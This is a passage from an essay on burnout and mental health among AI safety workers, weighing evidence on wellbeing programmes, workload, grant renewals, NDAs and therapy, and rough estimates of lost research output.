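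Much of this research took place in health care, including 12 of the 13 samples in Bes and colleagues' analysis and 28 of the 52 reviews that Aust and colleagues combined. A nurse's workload depends largely on how many patients arrive. In one of the workload studies, staff at four clinics grew by 50%, which left each doctor with less to do. An AI safety team that grew by 50% might run more experiments instead, because its members choose much of their own work and never run out of it. To reduce each person's workload, the team would also have to agree on what to leave undone.

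### Why wellbeing programmes can look useless

Workers who took part in resilience training, mindfulness and other individual wellbeing programmes, including apps, which are the cheapest option for an employer, were no better off on a range of measures than those who didn't. Fleming reported this in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, using a survey of 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations.

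The survey took place only once, so the result depends on who signed up. Suppose a mindfulness course lowers stress from 6 to 5 on a ten-point scale, but the people who take it started a point more stressed than their colleagues. After the course everyone scores 5, and a survey would suggest that the course had no effect.

Selection bias can also make a programme look better in a survey than it is. *Estimating effects of individual-level workplace mental wellbeing interventions* (Fleming, 2023), an earlier working paper with a smaller sample, describes a randomised trial of a workplace wellness programme in which users were already healthier than non-users. The trial found few benefits, and a second large trial found no benefit for wellbeing either. Prominent supporters of wellness programmes have criticised both trials. Fleming tried to correct for selection by comparing participants with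 similar non-participants, but this works only for differences that the survey recorded.

Even a successful programme may do little for a whole workforce. Fleming discusses a trial of a mindfulness app that benefited volunteers, who made up about 13% of the staff. If the app had lowered each user's stress by one point, average stress across the workforce would have fallen by 0.13 points.

These programmes were meant to promote wellbeing among staff in general, so Fleming's results don't count against therapy for someone who is already depressed. An organisation with a small budget could reasonably cancel the app and spend the money on treatment for the few who need it.

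### Deadlines, contracts and the example managers set

Several risks on the WHO's list are common in AI safety, including constant deadlines, little control over workload and job insecurity. The list also includes living where you work and living away from family during an assignment. Fellows who move to another country and share a house with colleagues may face both.

Testers can't move a company's launch date, but their employer can decide how often the same people work towards one. It could split testers into two teams that take turns testing new models, and give each team a few quiet days after a launch. It could also set a minimum testing period and refuse requests that don't allow for it. Refusing is harder for a government body that relies on companies to volunteer their models, because a rushed test may be better than none. Companies can more easily set a minimum for their own testers.

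Staff often know best which demands are avoidable. In nine of the 13 samples in Bes and colleagues' analysis, workers helped design or carry out the changes, and those changes reduced exhaustion by 0.34 standard deviations. In one hospital study, a team drawn from three units identified problems and proposed solutions. A research manager could start by asking everyone to name one task the team should stop doing, then drop two or three of them. If nothing changes, staff will probably become more cynical.

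Funders have the most influence over job insecurity. One commenter on Hazell's post argued that a structural problem can be fixed once, whereas individual support has to grow with the workforce. Longer grants would be such a structural fix, but the same budget would fund fewer people. With $1.2 million and salaries of $100,000 a year, a funder can support 24 people for six months or 12 people for a year, so the longer grants would give 12 people more security, but 12 others would be rejected.

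Deciding on renewals earlier avoids most of that trade-off. A researcher on a six-month grant who hears about renewal in the final week may spend the last two months applying for other jobs. If the funder decides at the end of month four, a researcher who is renewed can spend those two months on research, and one who isn't has time to look for work while still being paid. A funder could also promise two extra months' pay to anyone it doesn't renew, which would cost about $17,000 per person at the same salary. These changes would make it easier to sign a lease, but nobody seems to have tested whether they improve mental health in AI safety.

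Evidence on the effects of leadership training, beyond what managers learn, is mixed. Aust and colleagues found contradictory results on whether it improves workers' health or working conditions, even though the reviews covered 310 studies. Managers' own behaviour may matter more. When OpenAI shut down for a week, its executives reportedly planned to keep working, and an ambitious employee could easily take that as a hint to do the same. A manager who names a deputy, goes away for two weeks and doesn't answer messages shows staff that the team can cope, or quickly learns that it can't.

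A reader of Hazell's post who was hoping to enter the field suggested that new staff write down, before starting a job, what is likely to burn them out and what they plan to do about it, then share the plan with their manager and ideally the whole team. Colleagues would then understand why someone never replies on Saturdays. Managers should share their own plans first, because a newcomer on probation is unlikely to admit to a limit if nobody else has.

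What earns people status is harder to change than leave policy. If a mentor's endorsement decides whether a fellow gets an extension, and the mentor is impressed by people who are in the office on Sunday, it makes sense for the fellow to work on Sunday. Telling fellows to rest won't change that, but programmes could ask mentors to judge only the work, and could let fellows know they have asked. Managers can also choose what to praise. The Generator participant whose account of burnout appeared in August noticed that some senior people were excellent in a crisis but much less reliable about ordinary things such as giving clear instructions. A team that praises only last-minute rescues will probably need more of them than one that also thanks people for planning well.

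Organisations could also bring together people who face the same problem at different employers, as the engineer from another safety-critical industry described. Once their employers have agreed on what they can share, testers might meet monthly to compare methods or discuss how to report an ambiguous result. These groups shouldn't become their members' only source of support. A commenter on the LessWrong post, referring to the Berkeley groups, warned against letting the same people serve as research colleagues, career advisers and mental health support.

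### Therapy for people bound by secrecy

According to the LessWrong post, people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement can't tell an outside therapist what their stress is about. A reader asked whether OpenAI forbids this or the problem was hypothetical. There seems to be no public answer, and agreements differ between employers.

In *Therapy After an NDA-Restricted Exit*, the therapist Annie Wright advises people who have left a job not to assume either that a non-disclosure agreement forbids therapy or that therapy is exempt from it. Wright recommends asking a lawyer about the agreement and the therapist about the limits of confidentiality. A therapist's duty of confidentiality restricts what the therapist can repeat, but it doesn't give the client permission to reveal an employer's secrets.

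Clients bound by a confidentiality agreement can still tell a therapist a good deal because, as Pendse and colleagues observe, the agreement may not cover feelings. A tester could say, "I saw something at work that frightened me, I can't tell you what it was, and I've slept four hours a night since." A therapist could work on the fear and the lost sleep without knowing which model was involved. Vagueness is a bigger obstacle when the client is deciding whether to object to a particular launch, because the details determine whether the objection is justified. That client may need a lawyer or a trusted colleague as well as a therapist.

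Employers could remove much of the uncertainty with a paragraph in the contract. It might allow staff to tell a licensed clinician about the general nature of their work and how it affects them, as long as they don't reveal technical details or identify unreleased models. For staff who need to say more, the employer could arrange access to a few therapists who have signed their own confidentiality agreements. A company can't waive a government's secrecy rules, so people who handle classified material would need a clinician with the right clearance.

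An employer that pays for therapy should not learn which staff use it. It could give everyone a fixed allowance, or have an outside insurer handle the claims and report only the total. Staff should be free to choose their own therapist, since some will never trust one their employer selected. They also need a clear explanation of when a therapist has to break confidentiality, for example because someone's life is in danger.

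### How much output is at stake?

For the August post, Hazell asked an AI model, Fable 5, to estimate how much work the field loses to poor mental health. The estimate was 6 to 7% of total output, with an 80% interval of about 3 to 13%. Hazell had only skimmed the model's report, but found the estimate reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

The table applies these figures to an organisation with 40 staff. It assumes a measure such as better management or a therapy budget removes a fifth of the loss.

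| Output lost | Full-time posts lost | Posts recovered | Time recovered per person in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 0.24 | 14 minutes |
| 6.5% | 2.6 | 0.52 | 31 minutes |
| 13% | 5.2 | 1.04 | 62 minutes |

If a post costs $200,000 a year, the middle row is worth $104,000 a year, or $2,600 per employee, which would easily pay for a modest therapy budget. But the last column shows that an employer could easily waste this gain, since a compulsory one-hour weekly wellbeing meeting would take up twice as much time as it recovered.

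None of the inputs is reliable. The survey behind Hazell's post didn't measure output, although 52% of respondents said their difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. One can get 6.5% by assuming that each of those people loses an eighth of their output and nobody else loses any (0.52 × 12.5%). The model may have used a different method, but any such estimate requires turning a word like "moderately" into a number. The overall loss would be 2.6% if that word meant 5%, and 13% if it meant 25%.

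The assumption that a measure removes a fifth of the loss is even weaker, because nobody has tested how such a measure affects the output of AI safety staff. Exhaustion can fall without output rising by the same proportion. Employers also can't affect some causes of the loss, such as bereavement or long-standing illness.

The calculation may also leave out the largest loss, which is staff departures. If it takes six months to replace a senior researcher and bring the successor up to speed, preventing one departure a year saves about half a post, as much as the middle row. In the survey, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Nobody knows how many will go, or how many would stay if their employer treated them better.

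Employers should be suspicious of figures stated with more confidence. A Deloitte report supporting a 2017 British government review estimated that workplace mental health programmes return four times what they cost. Fleming checked the report's sources and found only two studies with original results on such programmes. One evaluated healthy-living advice at a single firm, and the other evaluated telephone treatment for depression.

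Hazell also estimated, using what the post called "fake math", that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. A simple calculation supports the lower figure: one per cent of a workforce of 3,000 is 30 posts, worth $6 million a year at $200,000 each. Funders would still have to find a measure that achieves this reduction.

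The case for cheap changes doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Deciding on renewals two months earlier costs a funder almost nothing, so it would be worth doing even if the field lost only 1% of its output. A programme costing $100,000 a year needs better evidence, and an organisation could collect some by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its teams. Employers also shouldn't make output their main reason for acting, because Aust and colleagues found that giving workers more control was more likely to improve their health when the employer's aim was their wellbeing rather than saving money.

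### Do motivation and stress come from the same place?

One commenter on Hazell's post agreed with most of the proposals but thought the problem would be hard to solve. People change careers and work hard because they believe that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that too few people are trying to prevent it. The same belief makes them anxious, so an employer who tried to remove their anxiety by playing down the danger might remove their motivation as well.

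The commenter is probably right about the cause, but the motivation and the harm it produces can still be separated. The danger of fires motivates firefighters and can also harm them. A better rota lets them sleep without making fires seem less dangerous. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who learns in March that their contract will be renewed in June has just as much reason to care about AI as before.

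Much of the strain also comes from things that motivate nobody, such as unclear instructions and waiting for grant decisions. The job demands–resources model suggests that support and control can protect people even when demands stay high. Participants in the trial of online CBT for climate distress felt much better without reporting a clear drop in environmentally friendly behaviour.

The objection is stronger for status and guilt. Some people work longer because their colleagues admire it or because they feel ashamed to stop, and they may work less if an employer changes that. Whether the field loses anything depends on what the extra hours were producing. An organisation could test this by asking a few teams to stop work at a fixed time each day for three months, then having someone who doesn't know which teams took part judge the quality of every team's results.
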